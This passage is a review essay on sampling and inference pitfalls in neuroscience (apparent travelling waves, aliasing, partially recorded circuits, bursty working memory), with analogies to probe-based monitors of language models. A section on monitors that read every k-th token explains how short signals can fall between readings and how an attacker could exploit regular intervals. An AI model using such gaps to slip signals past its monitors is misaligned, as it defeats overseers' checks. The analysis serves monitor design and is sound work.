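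These scores are much higher than the 0.80 that Rogers and colleagues reported for the same kind of robot model, but the two studies tested different things. Rogers and colleagues predicted the outcome of new attempts, while Mahato and Ren looked for the final steps of attempts that had failed. Mahato and Ren's training and test runs also shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC of the layer-16 probe fell to 0.689. At their chosen threshold, the probe also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with an unaltered image. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 such episodes even without a monitor. Mahato and Ren didn't test the residual stream, so their high scores are not evidence that feedforward states are better to monitor.

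## Travelling brain waves and widely spaced electrodes

Electrodes have positions in space, unlike a language model's units, and neuroscientists use the order in which electrodes respond to infer how activity moves through the brain. If the signal peaks at one electrode after another from the back of the head to the front, a wave appears to be travelling forward across the cortex, the folded sheet of tissue at the brain's surface. Researchers have reported such waves since at least 1949, and some think the waves coordinate distant regions. Others suspect that many of them are a few fixed regions becoming active in turn.

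### What electrodes pick up

Neurons signal by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike that reaches another neuron causes a slower, weaker voltage change there, which may make the second neuron fire. An electrode inside the tissue can record the spikes of nearby neurons. It also records the local field potential, a slower signal that comes largely from the inputs neurons receive, including neurons millimetres away. Outside the head, EEG measures voltages and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields, but neither can pick out the spikes of single neurons.

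Every sensor records a weighted sum of many sources because electric fields spread almost instantly through the brain, the surrounding fluid and the skull. This spread, called volume conduction, affects MEG less, but MEG sensors sit further from the cortex, which also mixes the sources.

Mixing can make two fixed sources look like movement. Suppose region A produces a pulse $s(t)$ and region B produces the same pulse a time $\tau$ later. An electrode that gets a share $1-w$ of its signal from A and $w$ from B records

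$$(1-w)\,s(t) + w\,s(t-\tau) \approx s(t - w\tau),$$

as long as the delay is short compared with the pulse. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, an electrode near A with $w = 0.1$ peaks at 2 ms, one halfway between the regions at 10 ms, and one near B with $w = 0.9$ at 18 ms. On a map of the scalp, the peak times rise smoothly from A to B, although nothing has moved between them.

Researchers call such a plot a phase latency map. To test for a wave, they often correlate the time each electrode reaches a given point in the cycle with its distance along the supposed path. A correlation near 1 counts as evidence of a wave.

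### Two regions active in turn

Orsher, Rom and colleagues (2024), in *Sequentially activated discrete modules appear as traveling waves in neuronal measurements*, tried this test on activity they knew was not a wave. In a computer model of a human head, they activated two regions 11 cm apart, one 20 ms after the other, and calculated the resulting EEG. The correlation was 0.98. It was high at every distance they tried and fell only slowly as the delay grew. Filtering the signal to a narrow frequency band, a routine step in EEG research, raised the correlation further. The simulation had no noise, and it used 63 electrodes from a dense set-up of 343, so a shortage of electrodes didn't cause the apparent wave.

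They then worked out when the two cases become hard to tell apart, using a model with one spatial dimension. Each region produces a bell-shaped bump in space and time:

$$V(x,t) = \sum_{i=1,2} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{(t-t_i)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Let $\Delta x$ be the distance between the regions and $\Delta t$ the delay. Halfway through the sequence, both bumps are equally high, and the curvature of $V$ at the midpoint has the sign of $\Delta x^2/4\sigma_x^2 - 1$. If $\Delta x$ is less than $2\sigma_x$, the curvature is negative, and the recording shows one peak that slides from the first region to the second. If $\Delta x$ is greater than $2\sigma_x$, a dip in the middle reveals two separate regions. The width $\sigma_x$ includes the spread between the source and the sensor, so a blurrier instrument can merge regions that are further apart. The latency correlation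 stayed high even when $\Delta x$ exceeded $2\sigma_x$ and the dip was visible, so it is a poor test for waves in those cases.

The sliding peak also has a speed. At the midpoint it is

$$v = \frac{\Delta t}{\sigma_t^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2\,\Delta x}{4\sigma_x^2 - \Delta x^2}.$$

With $\sigma_x$ = 3 cm and both $\Delta t$ and $\sigma_t$ at 20 ms, regions 4 cm apart give a speed of 0.9 m/s, and regions 5.5 cm apart give 4.3 m/s. Nothing in the model travels at either speed, though both look plausible for a brain wave. In two dimensions, Orsher and colleagues got patterns resembling plane, radial and spiral waves by changing only the shapes and positions of the two bumps.

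### Spikes beneath a smooth field

Orsher and colleagues looked for the same effect in real tissue. They removed turtle brains with an eye still attached, flattened the visual cortex onto a grid of electrodes 0.1 mm apart, and showed images to the eye. The slow part of the field potential, below 2 Hz, travelled across the cortex at about 1.8 mm per second, with latency correlations close to 1.

In an example trial, the researchers tested whether the times at different electrodes departed from a single cluster. The p-value was 0.85 for the field and well below 0.01 for the first spikes, so only the spikes clearly fell into separate groups. When the researchers averaged each electrode's firing with that of its neighbours, two groups stood out more clearly, on either side of a known border between two areas of turtle cortex. Six recordings from four animals gave consistent results. The field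 and the spikes came from the same electrodes, so the more local signal revealed the groups without a denser grid.

In the reviews published with *Sequentially activated discrete modules appear as traveling waves in neuronal measurements*, reviewers noted that the grouping varied between trials, especially for spikes. Orsher and colleagues replied that single neurons' spike times are variable, and that the grouping became clearer with the local average. The reviewers also asked how far the turtle results apply to humans. Orsher and colleagues answered that the basic excitability of the tissue is similar and that they expect no large differences in how fields and spikes spread. But they could make the comparison only for slow waves, because there were too few spikes to test the faster ones.

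A harder objection is that inputs might travel as a wave while spikes come in bursts. According to *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (2024), fewer than 1% of neurons in a patch of cortex spike as some waves pass over it. Orsher and colleagues accept that a wave of inputs could prime neurons that then fire in groups. If so, a smooth field would reflect a real wave of inputs but would be a poor guide to the firing.

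The reviewers also asked how small the groups must be for a sequence of them to count as a wave. Neurons are separate cells, so at the finest scale every wave is a sequence of discrete events. Researchers who claim that activity travels therefore have to specify a scale, and Orsher and colleagues argue that they should check for separate groups at each scale.

### One pair of sources, two directions

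The dispute also concerns recordings from people. *Travelling waves observed in MEG data can be explained by two discrete sources* (Zhigalov and Jensen, 2023) studied the alpha echo, a response at about 10 cycles per second to randomly flickering images. Earlier EEG studies had described the echo as a wave moving from the back of the head to the front at about 2 m/s. In MEG recordings from 18 people, Zhigalov and Jensen also found that delays grew with distance, but the apparent wave moved from the centre towards the sides at about 10 m/s.

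They estimated where in the brain the signal came from and found two stable sources. One, in the primary visual cortex, responded most strongly about 100 ms after the flicker. The other, further forward in the parietal cortex, peaked at about 200 ms. When they put these two sources into a model of the head, the simulated MEG closely reproduced the recorded pattern, and the simulated EEG showed a wave from back to front. The direction of the wave therefore depended on whether it was measured with MEG or EEG.

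This is good evidence that two sources are enough to explain the alpha echo, but it doesn't show that there are only two. Zhigalov and Jensen conclude that two sources explain the echo as well as a travelling wave does, and they don't extend this explanation to waves recorded inside the skull.

### The case for real waves

In *Global Neuromagnetic Cortical Fields Have Non-Zero Velocity*, Alexander, Nikolaev and colleagues (2016) give three reasons why local sources can't fully explain the waves, adapted from work by Freeman and Barrie. A field spreading passively from one source would not produce phase differences as large as those observed. A collection of noisy sources, blurred by the skull, would not produce orderly motion. If a chain of linked oscillators activated in the right order, the sequence would be so much like a wave that researchers would still need to explain what it does.

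The first reason rules out a single source, but not two sources with a delay between them. Blurring alone can't create apparent movement, as the second reason states, but the simulations show that blurring plus one delay can. The third reason is persuasive for a long chain of regions, where whether to call the sequence a wave is mostly a question of terminology. With only two regions, a researcher who infers a wave will wrongly conclude that the cortex between them became active in sequence.

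Alexander and colleagues' argument about averaging is stronger. Waves that start at different points in their cycle can cancel when researchers average many trials, leaving what looks like a fixed source. In one person's MEG data, a wave model correlated at only 0.30 with the average over all trials. After they sorted the trials into six groups with similar phase patterns, the correlation was above 0.6 in five of the groups. Zhigalov and Jensen averaged over trials, so they could have missed waves that varied from one trial to the next. But signals from different sources still mix in single trials, so finding more waves there doesn't rule out that a few delayed sources produced them.

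Recordings from inside the brain avoid most of the mixing. In *The dominance of large-scale phase dynamics in human cortex*, Alexander and Dugué (2026) used depth electrodes that doctors had implanted in 23 people. They reasoned that if small sources or local waves produce the scalp patterns, phase within the cortex should vary mostly over short distances. Instead, the longest wavelengths they could measure, roughly 8 to 16 cm, had the most power. The trend was statistically significant in 19 of the 23 people. Volume conduction inside the cortex reaches less than 1 cm, which is shorter than the 2 cm minimum wavelength they considered.

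One reviewer of Alexander and Dugué's paper remained sceptical because they had not tested their multi-step method on simulated cortical activity with a known answer and a realistic model of the electrodes. Alexander and Dugué replied that volume conduction was too short-ranged to matter and that they had checked the method by adding artificial waves to real recordings. The reviewer answered that a simulation would test the whole method, not just the effect of volume conduction. The reviewer's point seems fair, although the artificial waves are a substantial check.

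Even if the method is accurate, long wavelengths do not prove that there is a smooth wave. If one half of the cortex had one phase and the other half had another, most of the power would also be at the longest wavelength. The result is evidence against small, isolated sources, but much weaker evidence against large regions that are active in turn. Alexander and Dugué write that their sparse electrodes could not show whether phase changed smoothly.

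In *Macroscale traveling waves evoked by single-pulse stimulation of the human brain* (2024), Campbell, Davis and colleagues delivered 17,631 electrical pulses through electrodes in 21 people with epilepsy and checked whether responses came later at more distant electrodes. The relationship between distance and delay was significant for about 14 to 28% of the stimulated sites, depending on the measure, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Speeds ranged from 0.1 to 9.6 m/s, which is plausible for signals travelling along nerve fibres. Volume conduction is nearly instantaneous, so it would not produce these delays. This is good evidence that activity spreads from the stimulated site, but separate regions connected to it by fibres of different lengths would also respond in order of distance.

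### Aliasing and blurring

Electrodes placed too far apart can also give misleading readings. *DMT alters cortical travelling waves* (Alamia, Timmermann and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule that a row of electrodes can detect waves longer than twice the electrode spacing and shorter than the row. The lower bound is the spatial Nyquist limit.

Take electrodes 3 cm apart, for which the limit is 6 cm, and a wave of 3.6 cm moving to the right. From one electrode to the next, the wave goes through 3/3.6 of a cycle, or 300 degrees. The electrodes can't distinguish a lag of 300 degrees from a lead of 60 degrees, because both give the same readings at every moment. For electrode number $n$, at $x = 3n$ cm,

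$$\cos 2\pi\left(\frac{3n}{3.6} - ft\right) = \cos 2\pi\left(\frac{3n}{18} + ft\right).$$

The right-hand side describes an 18 cm wave moving left. If the frequency $f$ is 10 cycles per second, a wave travelling right at 0.36 m/s appears to travel left at 1.8 m/s. This is aliasing, and no analysis of those readings alone can undo it. Electrodes less than 1.8 cm apart would show the true wave.

Tissue blurs the brain's signal before it reaches the electrodes. If the blur is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a wave of length $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$ of its amplitude. With $\sigma$ = 2 cm, an 18 cm wave keeps 78% and a 3.6 cm wave keeps 0.2%. Adding electrodes would help average out sensor noise, but it couldn't recover detail that the blur had weakened to far below the noise.

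Blurring also protects against aliasing because it removes the short waves that would cause it. In the head model of *Head-Specific Spatial Spectra of Electroencephalography Explained*, wavelengths under 5 cm contribute less than 0.32% of the energy on the scalp. A 3.6 cm wave would therefore cause more aliasing in widely spaced electrodes inside the skull than in EEG. For MEG sensors worn close to the head, *Pragmatic spatial sampling for wearable MEG arrays* estimates that aliasing accounts for about 4 to 5% of the signal's variance with 60 to 100 sensors, and treats it as noise.

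Common statistical checks don't solve the mixing problem. Alamia and colleagues measured waves with five electrodes along the middle of the head and compared their strength with the strength after shuffling the electrodes' order. Shuffling would destroy a smooth sequence of delays whether it came from a travelling wave or from two fixed sources. An apparent wave that passes this test is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from two fixed sources.

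### Reading every k-th token

A monitor that reads only every $k$-th token also samples at intervals. The calculation below is an inference from sampling theory, not a result from experiments on language models.

Suppose a probe can read a signal at $L$ consecutive tokens, and the signal is equally likely to start anywhere relative to the monitor's readings. The chance that at least one reading falls on it is

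$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{k}\right).$$

A monitor that reads every 16th token would have a 25% chance of sampling a four-token signal, so even a perfect probe would miss three out of four such signals. If the signal occurred four times at unrelated places, the chance of sampling it at least once would rise to 68%. The monitor would always sample a signal that lasted 16 tokens or more. Reading each token independently with probability 1/16 would mean reading the same number of tokens on average, but it would sample a 16-token signal only 64% of the time.

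Taking readings at regular intervals can also cause aliasing. In a table where every row takes 16 tokens, a monitor that reads every 16th token would read only one position in each row. With rows of 15 tokens, each reading would fall one position later in the row, so a pattern that repeats every 15 tokens would seem to repeat every 240. Varying the intervals would prevent this and make it harder for an attacker to place a short signal between readings.

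Averaging the activations in each block of 16 tokens would include every signal but dilute it, as in Google's mean probes. A four-token signal inside one block would keep only a quarter of its strength. Attention might help a sparse monitor by copying information from a short event into later tokens. If a probe could read that copy, $L$ would be longer than the event, and developers would have to measure $L$ for each signal.

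## Inferring a neural circuit from five per cent of its neurons

Better electrode spacing doesn't help with neurons the electrodes never pick up. Even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. To work out how such a circuit operates, neuroscientists often fit an artificial network to the recorded activity and study the fitted network instead. They have used this approach to propose mechanisms behind aggression and reward processing.

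A network fitted to a neural recording can reproduce it closely and still work differently from the circuit that produced it. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew.

### Two ways to hold a running total

They built two circuits of 500 neurons that add up an input over time, as a brain might do when it accumulates evidence for a decision. A single neuron can't hold the total for long because its activity fades. Without further input, it falls to about 37% of its starting level after one time constant, $\tau$. Both circuits follow the equation

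$$\tau\,\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + b\,u(t).$$

Here $z$ lists the activity of every neuron, $u(t)$ is the input, and $b$ sets how strongly each neuron receives it. The term $-z$ makes each neuron's activity fade, and $J$ contains the weights of the connections between neurons. The circuits differ mainly in $J$.

In a line attractor, one pattern of activity across the neurons excites itself almost enough to cancel its own fading. If the connections multiply a pattern by $\lambda$ (its eigenvalue), the pattern fades with time constant $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it would never fade, and the circuit could rest at any point along a line of possible totals, hence the name. Qian and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.999 for one pattern, giving a time constant of $1{,}000\tau$, and to 0.2 for all the others. The weights must be precise, because lowering $\lambda$ from 0.999 to 0.99 would cut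 the long time constant to $100\tau$.

In a feedforward chain, each pattern excites the next but not itself, so later patterns carry the signal after earlier ones have faded. Every eigenvalue is zero and every time constant is $\tau$, yet a chain of $D$ patterns can hold a memory for roughly $D\tau$. Small errors in the weights do much less damage than in a line attractor. Each pattern can involve all the neurons, so the chain may not be visible in the connections between individual cells.

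### The same diagnosis for both circuits

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit, which is 25 cells, and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. The researchers then computed a line-attractor score from earlier work on aggression,

$$\log_2(\hat\tau_1/\hat\tau_2),$$

where $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model. The earlier work had taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern faded more than 64 times as slowly as the next.

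The real line attractor's true score is about 9.6, so the fit recovered the right mechanism but underestimated its time constant. The chain's true score is 0 because all its time constants are equal.

The error arises because a chain of five variables can hold a memory for only about $5\tau$, so a five-variable model can produce slower activity only if some pattern excites itself. Researchers often make this worse by choosing the smallest model whose hidden variables account for a set share of the variance. For these two circuits, that rule would give at most two hidden variables.

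Circuits other than chains also cause this error. Qian and colleagues tested networks whose weights combined two or three patterns, again with all eigenvalues equal to zero. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons had a line attractor in one case and a plane of slow states in the other. In nonlinear networks, four fitting methods all produced wrong attractors, including steady oscillations that the original circuit did not have. Adding hidden units to the fitted network to stand in for the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

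### Two neurons, one of them recorded

The error can be calculated exactly for linear circuits in which random noise replaces the input. Let $B$ be the true weights and $\hat A$ the weights that a simple fit assigns to the recorded neurons. With unlimited recording time and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), Qian and colleagues show that

$$\hat A = P B S P^{\top}\,\big(P S P^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

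$S$ is the covariance matrix of the whole circuit, so $S_{ij}$ measures how neurons $i$ and $j$ vary together. $P$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the recorded neurons, so $PSP^{\top}$ is the covariance among them. $PBSP^{\top}$ is the covariance between the inputs to the recorded neurons, from anywhere in the circuit, and the activity of the recorded neurons.

The formula is a regression of input on recorded activity. If the recording covers every neuron, $P$ drops out and $\hat A = B$. Otherwise, the regression attributes input from unrecorded neurons to any recorded neurons whose activity is correlated with that input.

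Take two neurons with $\tau = 1$ and equal, independent noise, scaled so that an isolated neuron has a variance of 1. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight 4, there are no other connections, and we record only neuron 1. The covariances satisfy $(I-B)S + S(I-B)^{\top} = 2I$, which gives

$$S_{22} = 1, \qquad S_{12} = \tfrac{4}{2}S_{22} = 2, \qquad S_{11} = 1 + 4S_{12} = 9.$$

The estimate is then

$$\hat A = \frac{4\,S_{12}}{S_{11}} = \frac{8}{9}, \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{1}{1-\hat A} = 9.$$

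Both true time constants are 1. Neuron 1 has no connection to itself, but the fit gives it a strong one.

With a single recorded neuron and this noise level, the inferred time constant always equals the neuron's variance. Input from neuron 2 raises the variance of neuron 1 from 1 to 9, and a one-neuron model can match that variance only if its activity decays slowly, with a time constant of 9. For the last neuron in a chain of 500 with weights of 1, the same rule gives a time constant of about 25.

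The recording of neuron 1 is enough to reveal the error. Its autocovariance, which measures how activity at one moment varies with activity a time $s$ later, is $(9+8s)e^{-s}$, but the fitted model predicts $9e^{-s/9}$.

| Lag | True autocovariance | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.87 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 8.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.16 |

Both curves start at 9 with the same slope. The fit uses only these two properties of the recording, so it can match them exactly and still be badly wrong at longer lags.

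Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022) also describe comparing several lags as a remedy in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, a review of methods for incomplete recordings. They consider activity that spreads through a network, where each active unit activates $m$ others on average at the next step. In a random sample of units, the correlation between activity now and $k$ steps later is $c\,m^k$, where $c$ depends on the sampling. Suppose $m = 0.999$ and $c = 0.1$. An estimate from one step alone would give $m = 0.0999$, which implies that activity dies out almost at once, when it actually lasts for about 1,000 steps. The rate at which the correlation declines across lags gives the correct $m$ whatever the value of $c$, and in many networks a single unit is enough to measure it.

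Partial recording can therefore make a circuit look slower or faster than it is, and recording for longer does not correct either error if the analysis stays the same.

Checking longer lags can rule out a wrong model, but a model that passes may still have the wrong wiring. If neuron 2 had twice as much noise and drove neuron 1 with weight 2 instead of 4, neuron 1's activity would have exactly the same statistics. Qian and colleagues also tried a method that reconstructs a system's behaviour from delayed copies of the recorded signals, but it did not appear to distinguish the chain from the line attractor.

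### Why symmetric circuits are spared

A circuit is symmetric if the connection from any neuron to another has the same weight as the connection back. Its activity then splits into independent patterns that each fade at their own rate. With one recorded neuron, the formula becomes

$$\hat A = \frac{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i^2}{1-\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the neuron's share in pattern $i$. In a stable circuit every $\lambda_i$ is below 1, so no $w_i$ is negative. The estimate is an average of the true eigenvalues and can't exceed the largest of them. Qian and colleagues prove the same limit for any number of recorded neurons, so the fit can't contain a pattern slower than the slowest real one.

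For example, if two neurons excite each other with weight 0.9, the true time constants are 10 and 0.53. Recording one of them gives $\hat A = 0.81$ and a time constant of 5.3, which is too short but reflects a real slow pattern. The factor $1/(1-\lambda_i)$ gives slow patterns the most weight. A symmetric line attractor is therefore still visible in a small sample, as long as $1-\lambda$ for its slow pattern is small compared with the fraction of neurons recorded.

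The averaging argument fails for a chain because each pattern drives the next, so the patterns are not independent. Variance can therefore build up along the chain even though each pattern fades quickly.

This guarantee has limited practical use because a researcher who has to infer the wiring usually can't check whether it is symmetric. Qian and colleagues recommend stimulating the neurons directly. The effect of a push along a line attractor should persist, whereas in a chain it should move on to other activity patterns and disappear. Experimenters have begun such tests on a proposed line attractor in the hypothalamus, but it is still unclear how precisely they would have to target the stimulation to rule out a chain.

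### Recording different neurons in turn

Another approach is to change which neurons the instrument records as the experiment runs. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* by simulating 50 spiking neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but shared inputs from the rest. When they recorded only those 16, they inferred many connections among them that did not exist, even with 500 million time steps of data. They recovered the wiring well, including the absence of connections among the 16, when they spread the same amount of recording at random over all 50 neurons.

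This works because their estimate needs only each neuron's average firing rate and the covariance of each pair, at the same moment and one time step apart. They can calculate each covariance from the periods when the recording included both neurons, without guessing the missing spikes. But the recording must include each pair together for long enough. A microscope that scans steadily across the tissue would never record distant neurons at the same time. In the two-neuron example, alternating between neurons 1 and 2 would leave $S_{12}$ unknown.

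Soudry and colleagues then recorded two of the 50 neurons at a time, for 5.5 simulated hours. The estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and only 4 of the 448 connections had the wrong sign.

The method needs a lot of data. The minimum recording time grows roughly as $N/p^2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $p$ is the fraction recorded at any moment, so halving $p$ quadruples the minimum recording time. In a simulation with 1,000 neurons and the same 5.5 hours of recording, the method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength when it recorded all the neurons at once, 34.9% when it recorded a fifth of them at a time, and 16.1% when it recorded a tenth. Neurons that the instrument never reaches can still cause the method to infer false connections, although the 200 such neurons in this simulation had little effect.

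Rotation is much easier with a language model. A developer can run the same text repeatedly and record a different layer each time. If the software gives the same numbers on every run, the combined recordings are as good as a simultaneous recording of every layer.

### Correcting for a known sampling fraction

Researchers who want to know about a network's overall activity may not need its wiring. Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, studied neuronal avalanches, which are cascades of spikes that spread through a network. Suppose a recording catches each spike independently with probability $p$. If $P(n)$ is the share of avalanches with $n$ spikes, the share that appear to have $s$ spikes is

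$$P_{\text{sub}}(s) = \sum_{n\ge s}\binom{n}{s}\,p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,P(n).$$

When only a fraction $p$ of the neurons is recorded, a large avalanche of $n$ spikes appears as an avalanche of about $pn$ spikes. This suggests estimating the true size distribution $P$ from the recorded one, $P_{\text{sub}}$, as $P(n) \approx p\,P_{\text{sub}}(pn)$. The correction works well for large avalanches when their sizes follow a power law, as they do in networks close to the point where activity neither dies out nor explodes. It fails for small avalanches, and other distributions need other corrections.

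Levina and Priesemann applied the correction to recordings from 58 sites in cultures of about 50,000 rat neurons, so $p$ was roughly 0.001. They couldn't record the whole culture to check the result, so they discarded some of the sites and tested whether the corrected curves from smaller samples coincided. The curves matched in mature cultures but not in young ones. From the mature cultures, they inferred that avalanche sizes in the full network span six orders of magnitude, compared with three in the recording.

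The matching curves are good evidence about samples of up to 58 sites, but the inference extends to a network nearly a thousand times larger. The correction also assumes that neurons are sampled at random, whereas the electrodes formed a compact grid. Levina and Priesemann warn that such grids can distort avalanche sizes and recommend scattering electrodes across the network.

### Adding the wiring

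Anatomical data can rule out some of the mechanisms that fit a recording. In the two-neuron example, knowing that neuron 1 has no connection to itself would be enough to reject the fit.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested the value of such knowledge in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving patterns. They had a language model write and improve programs that predicted the activity of 36 neural units. The best program far outperformed standard forecasting methods on familiar kinds of visual motion, but its predictions became much worse for a new kind. It had mostly missed the connections from one visual area to the next and relied instead on connections within the second area that the simulated circuit lacks, much as Qian and colleagues' fits replaced a chain with self-excitation.

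In another search, the researchers told the language model which connections existed but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this search recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two areas. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller, and it handled the new kind of motion much better.

Part of that improvement came directly from the hints, which also stated that the second area had no internal connections. More importantly, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded all 36 units, so their study doesn't show how well a wiring diagram makes up for unrecorded neurons.

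The study does show how unrecorded input can make a comparison between models misleading. When the researchers removed the visual input from the circuit's own equations, they predicted activity less accurately than the average of past activity did. A researcher who lacked the visual input and ranked models by prediction error would therefore have rejected the correct model.

### Recovering a hidden state but not its dynamics

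A fitted model might contain accurate information about the unrecorded parts of a system and still be wrong about how they change. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested this on the classic equations for a nerve cell's voltage. Three hidden variables in the equations, $n$, $m$ and $h$, describe how far different gates in the cell's membrane are open. Zang and colleagues trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then fitted a decoder to estimate $n$, $m$ and $h$ from each model's internal state and the voltage.

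Accuracy is given as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than the average. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the decoder recovered the fast gate $m$ with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The voltage alone gave 0.976, but using the internal state removed about two thirds to three quarters of the remaining error.

Zang and colleagues then used the decoder to translate each model's dynamics into a rate of change for $m$ and compared it with the true equations at the same points. The average $R^2$ was only 0.27 for models with three internal variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six. One reason is that a gate's rate of change depends on its distance from equilibrium divided by its time constant. With a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the gate's value adds an error of 0.1 per millisecond to its rate of change. The translated dynamics can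 also have a separate error, which sometimes cancels the first and sometimes adds to it.

The test can detect correct dynamics. When Zang and colleagues applied it to the true equations rewritten in other coordinates, the $R^2$ for the rate of change was 0.995 and 0.970. A low score could partly reflect errors in the decoder, because the test evaluates the model and decoder together. But the gap also appeared in other kinds of model. Of these, the one that best predicted the cell's responses recovered $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.993 but its rate of change with only 0.41.

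Likewise, a probe's accuracy on a language model doesn't establish how the model updates the variable that the probe decodes.

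## Working memory: continuous, intermittent or silent activity

A line attractor would let a circuit hold a quantity after its input has stopped. Neuroscientists disagree about whether working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, works in a similar way. Much of the research concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. In a standard experiment, a monkey stares at a central point while a cue flashes at one of eight places around it. After a delay, the monkey has to look at the place where the cue appeared. The screen doesn't show the location during the delay, so the monkey's brain must store it.

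In the early 1970s, researchers found prefrontal neurons that kept firing through such delays. The *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on this firing in 2018. Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues argue in *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory* that the firing holds the memory. Lundqvist, Herman and Miller reply in *Working Memory* that nearly all the evidence for continuous firing comes from averages over many trials, and that on single trials neurons often fire in short, scattered bursts.

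### Storage in firing and storage in synapses

Constantinidis and colleagues define persistent activity as firing by single neurons that depends on the remembered item and lasts through the delay. They estimate that about a quarter of the neurons in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex fire this way when a monkey remembers a location. In the usual model, neurons that respond most strongly to similar locations excite one another, so a group activated by the cue keeps firing. The firing rate can rise or fall during the delay, as long as the same pattern across neurons still indicates the location.

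Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, proposed a rival account in which patterns of synapses, the connections between neurons, hold the item. When neurons respond to the cue, their firing temporarily strengthens some synapses. The firing can then return to normal while the synapses stay strong, much as a language model's key-value cache keeps information from earlier tokens. Later input unrelated to the item can reactivate the same group of neurons, because they now excite each other more easily.

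Bursts fit this account because each one can refresh the synapses before they fade. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, simulated a patch of cortex with 5,760 excitatory neurons that stored lists of words. The network reactivated the words in brief bursts and reproduced some features of human recall, such as better memory for the first and last words. In simpler models, an active neuron strengthens all its outgoing synapses. Fiebig and Lansner point out that such models can only revive groups of neurons that earlier learning has linked, so they made the strengthening of each synapse depend on activity in both the sending and receiving neurons. Constantinidis and colleagues object that this kind of strengthening lasts for minutes, which is too long for a memory that changes every few seconds. The simulation used a time constant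 of five seconds, so the objection depends on how quickly the real process fades.

Both sides agree that spikes matter. In a response printed with the essay by Constantinidis and colleagues, Lundqvist writes that spikes set the synapses and later read out the memory. The two sides disagree about whether neurons must keep firing between those two steps.

### How averaging hides bursts

Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second during bursts and not at all between them, and that it spends a fifth of the delay in bursts, at different times on each trial. At any given moment, the neuron is bursting on about 20 out of 100 trials. The average over trials is then 10 spikes a second throughout the delay, the same as if the neuron had fired steadily at that rate.

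The same thing can happen with probes on language models. If the average probe score over a thousand transcripts is 0.2 at every token, each transcript might score 0.2 throughout, or each might score 1 at a fifth of its tokens and 0 elsewhere. A monitor that uses each transcript's maximum score would flag every transcript in the second case and perhaps none in the first.

The spread between trials contains information that the average lacks. Researchers measure it with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. Suppose spikes occur at random at a rate $r$ within bursts, and we count them in windows of length $T$ that are short enough to fall either inside or outside a burst. If $p$ is the chance of a burst, then

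$$\text{Fano factor} = 1 + (1-p)\,rT.$$

With 20-millisecond windows and the numbers above, the Fano factor is 1.8, compared with 1 for a neuron firing at random at a steady 10 spikes a second.

Li, Constantinidis and Murray (2019), in *Testing burst coding models of working memory with spike trains from primate prefrontal cortex*, used a burst-coding model to predict that bursts should make the Fano factor rise during the delay. In recordings from monkeys, the Fano factor tended to fall, and most neurons with memory-related firing did not show the predicted pattern.

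That prediction fails if the neuron was already bursting before the cue. In the formula, going from steady firing to bursts raises the Fano factor from 1 to 1.8. But if the neuron spends a tenth of its time in bursts before the cue and a fifth afterwards, its average rate doubles and the Fano factor falls from 1.9 to 1.8. Lundqvist, Rose and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument from recordings in *Reduced variability of bursting activity during working memory*. They studied gamma bursts, brief surges of fast rhythmic activity in the local field potential that lasted 54 milliseconds on average. Burst timing followed the events of the task, so it varied less between trials once the task had begun. When they generated artificial spikes from the recorded burst times, the Fano factor fell about as much as it did for real spikes.

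This shows that bursts are compatible with falling variability, as long as most spikes occur inside them. The effect weakened when Lundqvist and colleagues added background firing between bursts. Constantinidis and colleagues had also already objected that the two signals may not be independent, because an electrode close enough to record spikes may pick up traces of them in the gamma signal. In that case, artificial spikes based on gamma bursts would partly copy the real ones. Lundqvist responded that the signal's narrow frequency range points to a true rhythm.

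Recording more neurons one at a time probably wouldn't settle whether the activity is continuous or intermittent. A neuron that fires 10 times a second during bursts produces, on average, about half a spike in a 54-millisecond burst, so a burst across the whole local network may not show up in a given cell. One neuron may also pause while another fires. Researchers have to record many neurons on the same trial to find out whether the whole population pauses.

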